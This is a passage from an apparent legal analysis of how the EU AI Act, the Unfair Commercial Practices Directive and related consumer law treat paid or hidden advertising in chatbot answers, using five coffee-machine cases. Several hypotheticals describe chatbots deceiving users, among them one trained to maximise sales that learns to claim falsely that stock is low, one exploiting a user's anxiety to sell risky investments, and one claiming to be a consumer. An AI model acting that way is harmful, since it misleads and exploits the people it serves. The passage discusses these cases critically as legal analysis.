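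A requirement to disclose commercial purpose could still be a good rule, but it would need its own definitions and should place the duty on the company that has the information. Article 50(1) has neither feature. Providers may still add a commercial disclosure to the AI notice, as long as the notice stays clear.

### The result in the five cases

The narrow reading gives almost the same result for all five coffee-machine cases. The last column shows what would change if a court adopted the broad reading.

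| Case | What Article 50(1) most likely requires | What the broad reading would add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Labelled advertisement below the answer | AI notice for the chatbot | Probably nothing, if the label is clear and the payment doesn't affect the answer |
| 2. Brand pays for an unlabelled mention in the answer | AI notice | That the brand has paid |
| 3. Shop tells its chatbot to favour high-margin machines | AI notice | That the shop has told it to favour certain machines |
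| 4. Commissions affect the ranking | AI notice | That the company earns commissions and that they affect the order |
| 5. Seller's agent offers a machine | AI notice; the Commission also expects the seller's name | Any payment from a manufacturer that influences the offer |

In the second case, the company that runs the chatbot knows which sentence the brand paid for. It can still comply with Article 50(1) by displaying "You are interacting with an AI system", although it may well be breaking consumer law.

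For the same reason, a regulator that wanted to test the broad reading in court should choose the second case. In the third case, it might have to fine a supplier for not revealing an instruction that the shop wrote.

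## Advertising elsewhere in the AI Act: content marking, deep fakes and the ban on manipulation

Other parts of the AI Act also affect advertising, but none requires a company to disclose that someone has paid for a recommendation. The marks and labels required by Article 50(2) and 50(4) only show whether AI produced the content. Article 5(1)(a) bans certain manipulative and deceptive AI techniques, which could in principle include hidden selling. The ban applies only if the technique causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and the harm from buying a somewhat overpriced coffee machine is well below that threshold.

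### The mark on a chatbot's text

Under Article 50(2), a chatbot's provider must mark the chatbot's text so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. The European Commission also requires the provider to make a means of detection available, because a mark alone does not satisfy the Article. A user who wondered about an answer could run it through a detection tool and get a readable result.

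In the second coffee-machine case, where a brand has paid for an unlabelled mention, the provider must mark the answer because AI generated it, and would have to add the same mark if the brand had paid nothing.

According to point 94 of the Guidelines, the mark concerns how content was produced, not who created it. A company's name is not normally personal data, so data protection law would probably not stop a provider from adding a sponsor's name to an answer's metadata. But Article 50(2) doesn't require this, and the Commission says providers need not record a piece of content's history at all.

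The marks would also be a poor way to find advertising. They are required on a chatbot's unsponsored answer but not on a slogan written by a human copywriter. Software that only ranks existing products is outside Article 50(2), even if commissions determine the order, because it generates no content. If a chatbot then writes a paragraph about the products, its provider has to mark the paragraph whether or not commissions are involved.

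### Deep fakes that sell

Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deep fakes visibly. The law firm Gleiss Lutz expects the Act's transparency duties to be significant for advertisers because of AI-generated product images, voice-overs and testimonials.

The Commission interprets "deep fake" broadly. The person or object in the picture need not exist, as long as it plausibly could, so a picture of an invented customer with a realistic face can count. The advertiser need not intend to deceive anyone. Content may also count if it would fool children or elderly people in the foreseeable audience, even if the average consumer would not be fooled.

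The Guidelines contain several examples from advertising:

| Advertisement | Does it need a deep-fake label? | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-generated video of a celebrity influencer promoting something | Yes | It shows a realistic performance that never took place |
| AI-generated product image that makes the product look better than it is | Yes | It can mislead people about the product's appearance, characteristics or use |
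| AI-altered video of a realistic synthetic influencer testing a real, sponsored product | Yes | It only displays what the product does, so it is not a creative work with lighter rules |
| Teleshopping-style video with simulated customers | Yes | It shows invented people using the product in order to persuade viewers to buy |
| Real car in front of an AI-generated background | No, unless it misleads people about the car | The car itself is authentic |
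| AI-generated mice arguing about cheese | No | Nobody would take it for real |

Suppose a shop photographs its coffee machine and uses AI to place it in a sunny kitchen. The image needs no label as long as the kitchen doesn't mislead customers about the machine. If the software also turns the plastic casing into brushed steel, the image needs a label. Even without that change, it could need one if the kitchen's proportions made a bulky machine look small enough for a narrow shelf.

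Viewers must be able to notice the label without special tools, so the invisible mark from Article 50(2) is not enough. The EU's voluntary code of practice proposes the labels "AI Generated" and "AI Modified" and an EU icon, according to Baker McKenzie's *AI generated marketing content*. Deep fakes in evidently artistic, creative, satirical or fictional works may carry a less intrusive disclosure. Advertisements don't qualify automatically, though the Commission accepts that some might.

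None of these labels discloses payment. Viewers who saw "AI Generated" on the synthetic influencer's video would learn that she isn't real, but not that a manufacturer sponsors her. A human influencer who secretly took money to praise the same coffee machine in an ordinary video would need no label under Article 50(4). A label also doesn't make an advertisement lawful. The shop that labelled its brushed-steel picture "AI Modified" might still be misleading customers about the casing, which is a matter for consumer law.

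Retailers have asked for an exemption for AI-generated advertisements, according to The Next Web's *Retailers want AI-generated ads exempt from EU transparency rules*. They argue that transparency rules could suppress legitimate commercial use. Their opponents reply that consumers have a right to know when the images and voices in advertisements are synthetic, and that an exemption would create a loophole where people are especially likely to be misled. The Guidelines contain no general exemption for advertising. The dispute is only about disclosing AI, so payment would remain undisclosed even if the retailers got no exemption.

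### Who has to add the label

The duty to label falls on the deployer, which may be the advertiser or its agency. If a coffee-machine manufacturer only commissions a video, the agency is the deployer. The manufacturer probably becomes a deployer too if it insists on an AI-generated influencer and controls how the agency uses the software to create her.

Employees who make the video under the agency's control are not separate deployers. The agency also keeps its duty when it hires freelancers, as long as they work under its responsibility and control. An influencer who regularly earns money from such videos acts professionally, so cannot rely on the exclusion for personal use.

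A platform that only displays someone else's deep fake is not a deployer. If OpenAI shows a manufacturer's finished picture below a ChatGPT answer, the duty to label it should therefore stay with the manufacturer or its agency. The Commission merely encourages platforms to preserve labels. It expects deployers to take proportionate steps to ensure that the audience sees the labels, such as putting conditions in their contracts with distributors.

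### Advertising copy and chatbot answers

AI-written advertising copy usually needs no visible label, because Article 50(4) covers text only if the deployer publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says this duty is narrower than it may first appear and uses ordinary commercial advertising to illustrate this.

The Commission excludes advertisements and product descriptions from the labelling duty unless they include claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability, which it regards as matters of public interest. "Rich espresso in 30 seconds" therefore needs no label, but "our capsules are better for the climate than filter coffee" may need one. The text must also be meant to inform the public, and it is less clear whether every such claim meets this condition. An advertiser could argue that its slogan is only meant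 to sell coffee.

Even a climate claim needs no label if a person has properly reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and at least check the facts, so correcting the spelling is not enough. If AI substantially changes the text after the review, the exception no longer applies. An advertiser could therefore lose the exception if it approves one slogan and then lets AI rewrite it for different audiences.

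A chatbot's answer to one user is normally outside this duty because nobody has published it. The Commission considers text published if a fairly large, indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it, whether at once or one after another. It says, for example, that a news summary needs no label if only the user who asked for it can see it. The same reasoning should apply to a sponsored answer about coffee capsules, even if it contains a climate claim.

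However, a prewritten advertisement that appears in thousands of answers is harder to exclude. Each user sees it in a private conversation, but many unrelated people read the same text one after another, so a regulator could reasonably call it published. An AI-written advertisement that makes a climate claim may therefore need a label, which would disclose only that AI wrote or altered the text.

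### What Article 5(1)(a) bans

The ban on manipulative and deceptive techniques began to apply on 2 February 2025, eighteen months before Article 50. It binds providers and deployers, so it could apply to a shop that rents a chatbot and writes its sales instructions. For most companies, the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than twice the maximum for breaching Article 50.

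The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques. Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* expanded the Act's list of banned practices in July 2026, but its new bans concern non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material.

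The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break the ban down into four conditions:

1. Somebody places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do this by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, which leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
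4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies only if a practice meets all four conditions, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm. The Commission wants the bans read narrowly because violating them interferes most with other people's freedoms and leads to the highest fines. These guidelines are not binding either.

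The second coffee-machine case easily meets the first condition, because a company has put the chatbot on the market. The other conditions are harder.

### Is a hidden sponsor a deceptive technique?

Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness. Most of the Commission's examples involve things people cannot consciously perceive, such as images shown too briefly to notice. In case 2, users don't know about the payment, but they can read the brand's name, so this category fits badly.

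Purposefully manipulative techniques typically exploit cognitive biases or personal vulnerabilities. A single paid mention may do neither, but a chatbot would come much closer to manipulation if it used a customer's earlier remarks about feeling inadequate as a host to sell them a more expensive machine.

"Deceptive" is the best fit. The Commission defines deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, with the aim or effect of deceiving people and influencing their behaviour in a way that undermines their autonomy. Accurate information can also mislead, as the Court of Justice held in a consumer law judgment that the Commission cites. A paid mention that looks like the chatbot's own advice therefore arguably misleads, even if every sentence in the answer is true and the company has only left out the payment.

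The regulator could also rely on the Commission's distinction between lawful persuasion, where people know that somebody is trying to influence them, and manipulation, which is usually covert. It would therefore have a decent argument that case 2 meets this condition, and a strong one if the chatbot falsely denied that anyone had paid.

An AI notice would not be a complete defence. The Commission accepts that deceptive techniques may distort people's behaviour despite a notice. Nor does the company need to have intended the deception, because AI systems can learn deceptive techniques in training if these improve their performance. For example, a chatbot trained to maximise sales might learn to claim falsely that only two coffee machines were left in stock, even though nobody told it to lie.

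### Would the user have decided differently?

Material distortion means more than a minor influence. The Commission considers that an informed decision requires knowing the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system may affect the person's behaviour. The user in case 2 doesn't know how payment has affected the advice. But they can still compare prices and read reviews, so the company could reasonably argue that one mention of a brand doesn't appreciably impair their decision. This argument would be weaker if the chatbot also left out better machines or discouraged the user from looking elsewhere.

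The distortion must also lead to a decision the person would not otherwise have taken. AIPPI's *Harmful Manipulation, Deception and Exploitation* notes the similarity to the UCPD, the EU's main law against misleading consumers, which applies nearly the same test to purchases and other transactional decisions. Under both laws, a likely effect is enough.

"Otherwise" could mean either "if the brand had not paid" or "if the user had known about the payment". Suppose 100 people ask the chatbot for advice, and 30 buy the sponsored machine without knowing that the brand paid. Only 10 would have bought it if there had been no payment, and 18 if the payment had been clearly labelled. The payment therefore produced 20 extra sales, but hiding it accounts for only 12 of them.

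The Commission describes manipulation as leading people to decisions they might not have made if "fully aware of the influences at play". This suggests the 12 sales are the relevant ones. Either way, case 2 could meet this part of the test, since some users would probably have bought another machine.

### Why €70 is not enough

Case 2 almost certainly fails the last condition. If the user buys a €190 machine when a €120 one would have suited them better, they lose about €70, or less if the more expensive machine has extra value to them. The European Commission's *Recital 29* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the ban, refers to "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests. The Commission also considers whether the harm is lasting, and people can usually return a coffee machine they bought online.

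The best argument for the other side is that small losses add up. If 100,000 users each lose €70, the total is €7 million, and the Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant. But it also says that the effects on individuals should be "material and significant in each case", so many small losses to different people don't seem to amount to significant harm.

Repeated losses to the same person might amount to significant harm. Recital 29 says that harms can accumulate over time, and somebody who let a chatbot guide most of their spending for years could lose thousands of euros to hidden sponsorship. However, it would be difficult to prove how much of that money they would have kept if they had known about the sponsorship.

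The Commission points out that consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so Case 2 can be illegal without falling under Article 5(1)(a).

### What recital 29 protects

Advertisers can also point to the last sentence of recital 29, under which common and legitimate commercial practices, for example in advertising, should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the applicable law. This should protect the labelled advertisement in case 1, provided it is otherwise lawful.

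It helps much less in case 2, because hidden advertising may well breach consumer law. But a breach of consumer law doesn't prove a breach of Article 5(1)(a), so the regulator would still have to establish significant harm and the other conditions.

The words "in themselves" also limit the protection. A labelled advertisement could still be part of a banned practice if the system combined it with, for example, inaudible messages and this caused significant harm.

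### When hidden selling would become a banned practice

Suppose the chatbot in case 2 sells investments, and a finance company pays its operator for each new customer. The operator has told the chatbot to recommend a high-risk product, present the recommendation as independent advice, and bring it up when users seem most anxious. A user writes that they have lost their job and are frightened about their debts. They invest their last €15,000 and lose nearly all of it.

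The Act would probably ban this. The claim of independence is deceptive, and the timing exploits the user's distress. Together they could seriously impair the user's judgement, and most people in that position would presumably have refused if they had known about the payment. The loss is severe, and the operator could have foreseen it. The Commission gives similar examples, including a chatbot that offers fraudulent products and causes significant financial harm.

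Whether the ban applies depends more on the size of the likely harm than on how devious the selling is. The Commission says it is manipulation when advertising secretly detects consumers' emotions and offers them higher prices when they are most likely to buy. But if the product were a coffee machine, the harm would probably be too small for the ban to apply. Selling a cheap product can cause enough harm, for example if a chatbot paid to recommend a €20 food supplement persuades somebody to stop taking essential medicine.

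A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers AI systems that take advantage of people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or particular social or economic circumstances. It doesn't require a deceptive technique, but the threshold of significant harm still applies. The Commission includes among its examples an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in low-income postcodes who are in serious financial difficulty. Loneliness alone doesn't count as a vulnerability under this ban, though exploiting it could fall under Article 5(1)(a).

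A company worried about either ban could reduce its risk by disclosing payments. The Commission encourages companies to give people the information they need for informed decisions, and considers such precautions when assessing whether they took reasonable steps to prevent harm. This gives sellers of risky investments a good reason to name their sponsors, but sellers of coffee machines have very little reason to do so because they are unlikely to cause significant harm.

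## Consumer law: the duty to make advertising recognisable

EU consumer law bans most hidden advertising, almost certainly including the second coffee-machine case, in which a brand secretly pays for a mention in a chatbot's answer. The main law is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD) of 2005. Lawmakers wrote the directive's rules on paid promotion with newspaper articles and lists of search results in mind, so some of the wording fits a conversation awkwardly. Two other directives, on e-commerce and on consumer rights, add further duties. All three directives work much better against payments from outside companies than against a shop that tells its own chatbot which products to promote.

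### Who and what the UCPD covers

The UCPD protects consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession. A café owner who wants a coffee machine for their kitchen at home is a consumer, but not if the machine is for the café. The duties fall on traders, meaning anyone acting for business purposes and anyone acting in a trader's name or on its behalf.

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) defines a commercial practice as any act, omission or communication by a trader directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. A paid recommendation clearly fits this definition. If nobody has paid and the chatbot company sells no coffee machines, there is normally no commercial intent to disclose.

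Consumer law applies to a chatbot's answers even though each user gets a different one. In *UPC Magyarország* (2015), a cable company gave one customer the wrong date for the end of a billing period. The Court of Justice held that this could be a misleading commercial practice even though it affected only one person and the company hadn't intended to mislead him.

The UCPD also covers companies outside the EU that target consumers inside it. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal to replace the Directive, confirms this. OpenAI therefore has the same duties towards a customer in Lyon as a French retailer does.

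### Commercial intent that isn't apparent

The most general rule is in Article 7(2), which appears in *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD)*, an online compilation of the Directive and its recitals. A trader breaches this part of it if:

1. the trader fails to identify the commercial intent of a commercial practice,
2. that intent is not already apparent from the context, and
3. the failure causes the average consumer to take a transactional decision that they would not otherwise have taken, or is likely to.

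This rule does not depend on articles, queries or rankings, so it applies directly to a chatbot's answer. In case 2, the paid sentence looks like the rest of the answer, and the user has asked a general-purpose chatbot for advice.

A line in the terms and conditions saying that "some answers may contain paid content" would probably not be enough. Article 7 also covers material information that a trader hides or provides in an unclear or untimely way, and the user would still not know which recommendations somebody had paid for.

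The third condition is the one a company would contest, perhaps by arguing that the user would have bought the same machine anyway. But a likely effect on a "transactional decision" is enough, and the Court of Justice interprets that term broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), it held that the term includes decisions directly related to a purchase, such as entering a shop. Following a chatbot's link to a manufacturer's website is arguably the online equivalent.

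In December 2021, the European Commission issued non-binding guidance on the UCPD, covering topics including search results, influencers and personalisation. This was almost a year before ChatGPT, so chatbot advertising has to be assessed by analogy. Video games may be the closest one, since people are probably about as likely to miss an advertisement in the middle of a conversation as in the middle of a game. Under the guidance, advertising inside a game should be clear and distinguishable from the play, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin (2022).

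In *StWL* (2021), the Court of Justice also considered an electricity supplier's advertisements that appeared among the messages in people's email inboxes. They had a grey background and the word "Anzeige" (advertisement) in place of a date, but the Court still saw a risk that users would confuse them with real emails. The case mainly concerned the rules for unsolicited messages, but the Court seems unlikely to be more lenient about an unmarked paid sentence in a chatbot's answer.

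### Paid articles

Annex I of the UCPD lists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. An authority doesn't have to prove that these practices affect consumers' decisions, so the company loses its main defence under Article 7(2).

Point 11 of the list bans using "editorial content in the media" to promote a product if a trader has paid for the promotion and the content doesn't make this clear.

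Payment is easy to establish. In *Peek & Cloppenburg* (2021), the Court of Justice held that payment need not be money and that anything with an asset value can count, as long as there is a definite link between it and the publication. In that case, a clothing retailer had given a fashion magazine free photographs for a feature promoting a shopping event in its stores. A manufacturer that gave a chatbot company free use of a valuable product database in return for favourable mentions would therefore have paid for them.

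It is less clear whether a chatbot's answer is editorial content in the media. Point 11 exists because readers trust an article more than an advertisement, and people may likewise trust a chatbot's answer more than an advertisement. The Commission accepts in its guidance that some influencers' posts can be editorial content, but doesn't clearly define which ones. However, a chatbot has no editor, and its answer goes to one person. A court that kept to the ordinary meaning of "media" could easily exclude chatbots.

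### Is a prompt a search query?

Point 11a, which has applied since May 2022, is a better fit. It bans traders from answering a consumer's online search without making clear which results are paid advertisements, or which products rank higher because someone paid specifically for that. Dutch law treats this as misleading under all circumstances, according to *Rules regarding the ranking of search results*, a page by the Dutch consumer authority ACM.

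Point 11a doesn't define "search query", but Article 7(4a), which the legislature added at the same time, refers to a query "in the form of a keyword, phrase or other input". "Which coffee machine should I buy for under €200?" is clearly a phrase, and it is a request to find products. A prompt like "write a poem about espresso" doesn't ask for products, so a paid brand name in the poem would have to come under Article 7(2) or point 11.

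It is harder to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as "search results". An answer that describes what the chatbot found on the web or in a catalogue presents search results in a new form, but no search takes place when the model writes from what it learned in training. A company could use this distinction as a defence, but it would be an odd one, because the user asks the same question and sees the same kind of answer either way. The recitals also define the service by what it does, referring to "online search functionality" and giving marketplaces, search engines and comparison websites only as examples.

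An answer written as a paragraph can also be a ranking, because the UCPD defines ranking as the relative prominence given to products, "irrespective of the technological means used". An answer that recommends one machine warmly and mentions two others in passing gives the first more prominence, even if it doesn't number them. In its 2020 guidelines on a related regulation, the European Commission also describes ranking as essentially a form of data-driven, algorithmic decision-making. If the answer names only one machine, there is no other product to compare it with, but point 11a also covers "any paid advertisement", so an authority wouldn't need to prove a ranking.

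The wording of point 11a seems broad enough to cover a shopping question to a chatbot that searches for products, though courts may hesitate to extend a blacklist, especially one that only the legislature can change. The purpose of point 11a fits as well. In a summary of the Commission's earlier guidance from 2016, Osborne Clarke reported the view that consumers expect search engines to display "natural" results and should be able to tell which results are paid. People presumably expect at least as much from a chatbot that answers like an adviser.

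### The company that takes the money

In case 2, the brand is a trader promoting its own coffee machine, so Article 7(2) can be used against it directly. The company that runs the chatbot might avoid Article 7(2) by relying on a ruling about a newspaper.

*RLvS* (2013) concerned a free German newspaper that printed two paid articles marked "sponsored by" instead of "Anzeige", the label required by the regional press law. The Court of Justice held that the UCPD could not be relied on against the publisher, because the articles promoted other companies' products and were not likely to affect anyone's decision to pick up the newspaper. Germany could still apply its own press law.

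A chatbot company should not be able to escape point 11a by arguing that it, too, only publishes what others pay for. According to the point's recital, when a trader has paid for a higher ranking, "the provider of the online search functionality" should inform consumers. The duty therefore falls on the company that takes the money, which makes point 11a more useful in case 2 than its narrow wording suggests.

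The newspaper ruling is also a weaker precedent where the chatbot company makes promises about its own product. The UCPD covers digital services such as ChatGPT. OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers. If that were false, OpenAI would be misleading people about a main characteristic of its service, which Article 6 of the directive prohibits if it is likely to affect their decisions. Some people would surely stop paying for a chatbot or using it for advice if brands could buy its recommendations, whereas a reader might not care whether a free newspaper contains two sponsored articles.

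Likewise, under the Commission's guidance, any online platform that is itself a trader and promotes or sells products to consumers must ensure that its own practices comply with consumer law, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission issues updated guidance*. Influencers can be traders or act on a trader's behalf, and Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* notes that the guidance covers virtual influencers. A chatbot with a name and a face is similar to a virtual influencer, and the companies behind it can be liable even though the chatbot itself cannot.

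### Explaining how products are ranked

Article 7(4a) applies when a trader lets consumers search for products offered by different sellers. The trader must provide general information on the main parameters that determine the ranking and their relative importance. This information must be in a specific section that users can reach directly and easily from the results page. The trader need not customise it to each query or reveal its algorithm.

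For the comparison chatbot in case 4, a link beside the answer could lead to a statement like this:

> We rank machines mainly by how well they fit your request, then by price and by the commission we earn.

The duty applies wherever the purchase takes place, so sending the chatbot's users to another website to pay does not remove it. Compliance is harder with a voice assistant, because there is no page to put a link on.

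Search engines are exempt from Article 7(4a) because a separate regulation already requires them to publish their main ranking parameters. OpenAI could probably rely on this exemption for ChatGPT. *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the DSA on 31 August 2026. The DSA is a different law from the one containing the exemption, but the two define search engines in similar terms.

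Point 11a contains no such exemption. If OpenAI tried to avoid Article 7(4a) by arguing that ChatGPT is a search engine, it would struggle to deny that ChatGPT's answers to shopping questions are search results.

### When a commission buys a higher place

Under the recitals to point 11a, payment can be indirect, such as an "increased commission per transaction" that specifically leads to a higher ranking. Ordinary listing fees and memberships don't count unless they are specifically for achieving a higher ranking.

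If the comparison chatbot ranks machines partly by commission, and a manufacturer raises its commission from €5 to €15 to move up the list, the company running the chatbot has to disclose this clearly with the results. If every shop pays the same 5% and the chatbot ranks purely by suitability, point 11a does not require disclosure.

A uniform commission is harder to classify. At 5%, the company earns €9.50 on a €190 machine and €6 on a €120 one. If the chatbot favours whatever earns the company the most euros, the more expensive machine ranks higher even though no seller has paid a higher rate or asked for a better place. It is doubtful that this is payment "specifically" for a higher ranking. The company would still have to disclose the commission as a main ranking parameter under Article 7(4a), but only in a general explanation that most users will never open.

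The Consumer Rights Directive (2011/83/EU) adds a similar duty for online marketplaces. Under Article 6a, a marketplace must explain its main ranking parameters and disclose whether the seller is a trader before the consumer is bound by a contract. A chatbot that lets users buy from other sellers inside the chat is probably a marketplace, since the definition covers any software that does this, but a chatbot that only links to shops probably isn't.

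Article 6a of the Consumer Rights Directive has no exemption for search engines. Qiu and Mei describe OpenAI's work on Instant Checkout, a way to buy products inside ChatGPT. If OpenAI offered this to EU consumers for other sellers' products, the directive would probably require it to explain the ranking, even if the UCPD's exemption applied.

### Identifying the advertiser

Most of these rules require a company to disclose that there is a commercial interest, but not whose it is. But under Article 6 of the E-Commerce Directive (2000/31/EC), a commercial communication that is part of an online service must be clearly identifiable as such, and so must the person or company on whose behalf it is made.

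The Directive defines a commercial communication as one designed to promote, directly or indirectly, a company's goods, services or image. It excludes information about a company compiled independently, particularly without payment. An independent comparison of coffee machines is therefore outside the rule, but the same paragraph falls within it if a manufacturer has paid for a favourable mention. This distinction suits chatbots well because it doesn't depend on layout, so nobody has to decide whether the paragraph is an article or a search result.

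Free chatbots are not exempt. In *Papasavvas* (2014), the Court of Justice held that an online newspaper could be an "information society service", the Directive's term for an online service, even if its income came from advertising rather than readers.

Annex II of the UCPD lists Article 6 among the EU's information requirements for advertising, and its Article 7(5) treats the information they require as material. A company that leaves out the sponsor's name therefore omits material information, although an authority would still have to show that the omission was likely to affect consumers' decisions.

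In case 1, the label "sponsored" identifies the advertisement and the name and logo identify the advertiser, so ChatGPT's current format should comply. In case 2, adding the word "Sponsored" beside the paragraph would satisfy only half of Article 6, because it wouldn't name the advertiser. "Paid for by Example Coffee Ltd" would identify both the advertisement and the advertiser.

### Characteristics of the machine, and of the chatbot

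The Consumer Rights Directive also requires sellers to tell consumers a product's main characteristics before an online purchase binds them. For a coffee machine, these might include its size, its type and the capsules it takes. A commission isn't a characteristic of the machine, so this duty doesn't require sellers to disclose one. The duty does limit the harm from slanted advice, because a customer with a narrow shelf can check the machine's width before ordering.

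Since 2022, the Consumer Rights Directive has covered digital services that people obtain in exchange for personal data, with some exceptions, so someone who opens a free account with a chatbot company may have a consumer contract with it. If brands can pay to influence the chatbot's answers, that is arguably a main characteristic of the service, and the company should disclose it before the user signs up. But this one-time disclosure wouldn't show which answers a brand had paid for, and people who use a chatbot without an account may have no contract.

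The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) separately requires a company that uses personal data from chats for advertising to tell users about this purpose, its legal basis and who receives the data. Users can also object to direct marketing at any time. These rules do not require the company to disclose that a brand has paid for a recommendation.

### The rules applied to the five cases

| Case | Commercial disclosure that consumer law requires | Main rules |
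| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Labelled advertisement below the answer | That it is advertising, and for whom; a clear label with the advertiser's name should be enough | E-Commerce Directive, Article 6; UCPD, Article 7(2) |
| 2. Brand pays for an unlabelled mention | That the brand has paid for the mention | UCPD, Article 7(2) and point 11a, possibly point 11; E-Commerce Directive, Article 6 |
| 3. Shop tells its chatbot to favour high-margin machines | Probably none, as long as the chatbot doesn't mislead customers about it | UCPD, Article 6 |
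| 4. Commissions affect the ranking | The main ranking parameters, and any commission paid for a higher place | UCPD, Article 7(4a) and point 11a |
| 5. Seller's agent offers a machine | The seller's identity | UCPD, Article 7(4); E-Commerce Directive, Article 6 |

Consumer law is strongest in case 2. Article 7(2) could still apply even if a court decided that a prompt isn't a search query and a chatbot isn't part of the media.

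In case 5, the UCPD fills a gap in the AI Act. The Commission expects an AI agent to name the company it acts for, but Article 50(1) gives this little support, and the UCPD gives it much more. An offer that describes a machine and gives its price is normally an "invitation to purchase". Article 7(4) of the UCPD then treats the identity of the trader, and of any trader on whose behalf it acts, as material information unless it is already apparent. A seller that uses an AI agent without identifying itself can therefore breach consumer law even if a court rejects the Commission's view of Article 50(1).

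This seller may still leave out the name of the manufacturer that pays it €15 for each machine sold, because the customer already knows the message is a sales offer and the seller is making it on its own behalf.

### Why the shop's instruction escapes

In case 3, the customer is on a shop's website, so the shop's commercial intent is apparent. Article 7(2) requires nothing more if "commercial intent" means only that the shop wants to sell coffee machines. One could argue that the term also includes the aim of selling three particular models. But a human salesperson may have the same aim, or a bonus for achieving it, and customers don't normally expect the shop to announce this.

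The more specific rules don't help either. Article 7(4a) covers only searches among products from different sellers, and this shop sells its own stock. Point 11a applies only when there has been a payment, and there was none here.

Strangely, this last condition can make disclosure depend on how the shop earns its extra money. Suppose a manufacturer pays the shop €15 per machine to have its model recommended first. If the chatbot's answers are search results, the shop must disclose the payment. If the manufacturer instead lowers its wholesale price by €15, and the shop moves the machine to the top because it favours high margins anyway, there is probably nothing to disclose, even though the shop earns the same amount and the customer gets the same advice. An authority could treat the discount as indirect payment if the manufacturer gave it in exchange for the higher place, but the authority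 would need evidence of that agreement.

A regulator could fall back on Article 7(1), which prohibits omitting material information that the average consumer needs. It would have to explain why a customer needs to know about a chatbot's sales instruction but not a salesperson's bonus. It could reasonably answer that the chatbot can ask about the customer's kitchen, budget and habits and then present the same three machines as a personal match each time, so the advice seems more tailored than it is. No ruling of the Court of Justice settles this, and a court would probably require more than an undisclosed preference to find a breach.

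The shop faces much greater legal risk if the chatbot lies. Article 6 prohibits deceiving consumers about "the motives for the commercial practice" if this is likely to affect a purchase. It would be misleading for the chatbot to say "I compared all our machines and chose purely on what suits you" if the system prompt gave priority to three models. It would also be misleading to answer "no" when a customer asks whether the shop earns more on the recommended machine, if it does. Point 22 of the blacklist bans falsely representing oneself as a consumer, so it could be unlawful for Marta, the shop's chatbot, to claim to have used the machine at home for two years.

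The simplest way for the shop to comply is therefore to make no claims about impartiality, which leaves customers no better informed about the instruction. Member states have limited room to fix this with stricter laws, because the UCPD sets a common level of protection that they generally can't exceed, although they may go further for financial services and property.

### Enforcement by authorities, rivals and consumers

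Member states choose whether courts or administrative authorities enforce the UCPD. Anyone with a legitimate interest under national law can take action, including competitors. A competitor sued in both the newspaper case and the magazine case, and competitors may also sue over chatbots. For example, a coffee-machine manufacturer has more reason than any single customer to investigate why a chatbot has stopped recommending its products.

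A court or authority can order a company to stop without proof that anybody lost money or that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also require the company to provide evidence for its factual claims, and treat them as inaccurate if the evidence is insufficient. The second power could be very useful against chatbot companies, because outsiders can't check whether payment influences the answers. An authority could ask a company that denies such influence to prove the denial. A company that had made no claim about its independence would have less to prove.

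In the hidden-payment cases, the authority would also need contracts and payment records. The EU regulation on cooperation between consumer authorities (2017/2394) requires member states to give these authorities powers to demand documents, trace payments and make test purchases.

Fines vary by country. When authorities coordinate action against infringements that affect several member states, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries concerned, or at least €2 million if the turnover is unknown. A company with a turnover of €500 million in those countries could therefore be fined €20 million or more.

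Consumers harmed by an unfair practice are entitled to remedies such as compensation, a price reduction or an end to the contract. Few people would sue over €70, but EU law allows consumer organisations to sue on behalf of many people. Small losses can be added together in such a case, but probably not under the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The organisation would still have to show that the hidden payment caused the losses.

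As of early December 2026, no European consumer authority or court appears to have taken widely reported action over advertising in a chatbot. ChatGPT's advertisements had been running in Europe for just over three months, and they are labelled, so they are not an obvious first target for enforcement.

The record on influencers suggests what enforcement might look like. In an EU-wide check of influencers' posts, authorities found that 80% of the influencers did not consistently disclose advertising, according to Search Engine Land's *80% of influencers fail to disclose advertising content, putting brands at risk*. The authorities marked 358 influencers for further investigation and, EUbusiness reported, would first ask them to follow the rules. Hidden advertising was thus common long after the UCPD had banned it, even in public posts that any official could read, and a sponsored answer in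 a private conversation is much harder to find.

The Commission's proposed Digital Fairness Act, published on 11 November 2026, would turn the UCPD into a regulation and keep its rules on misleading omissions and its blacklist. It would also let the Commission investigate some large cross-border infringements itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, so for now any case over a sponsored answer would have to start with a national authority or court.

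## The Digital Services Act after ChatGPT's designation as a search engine

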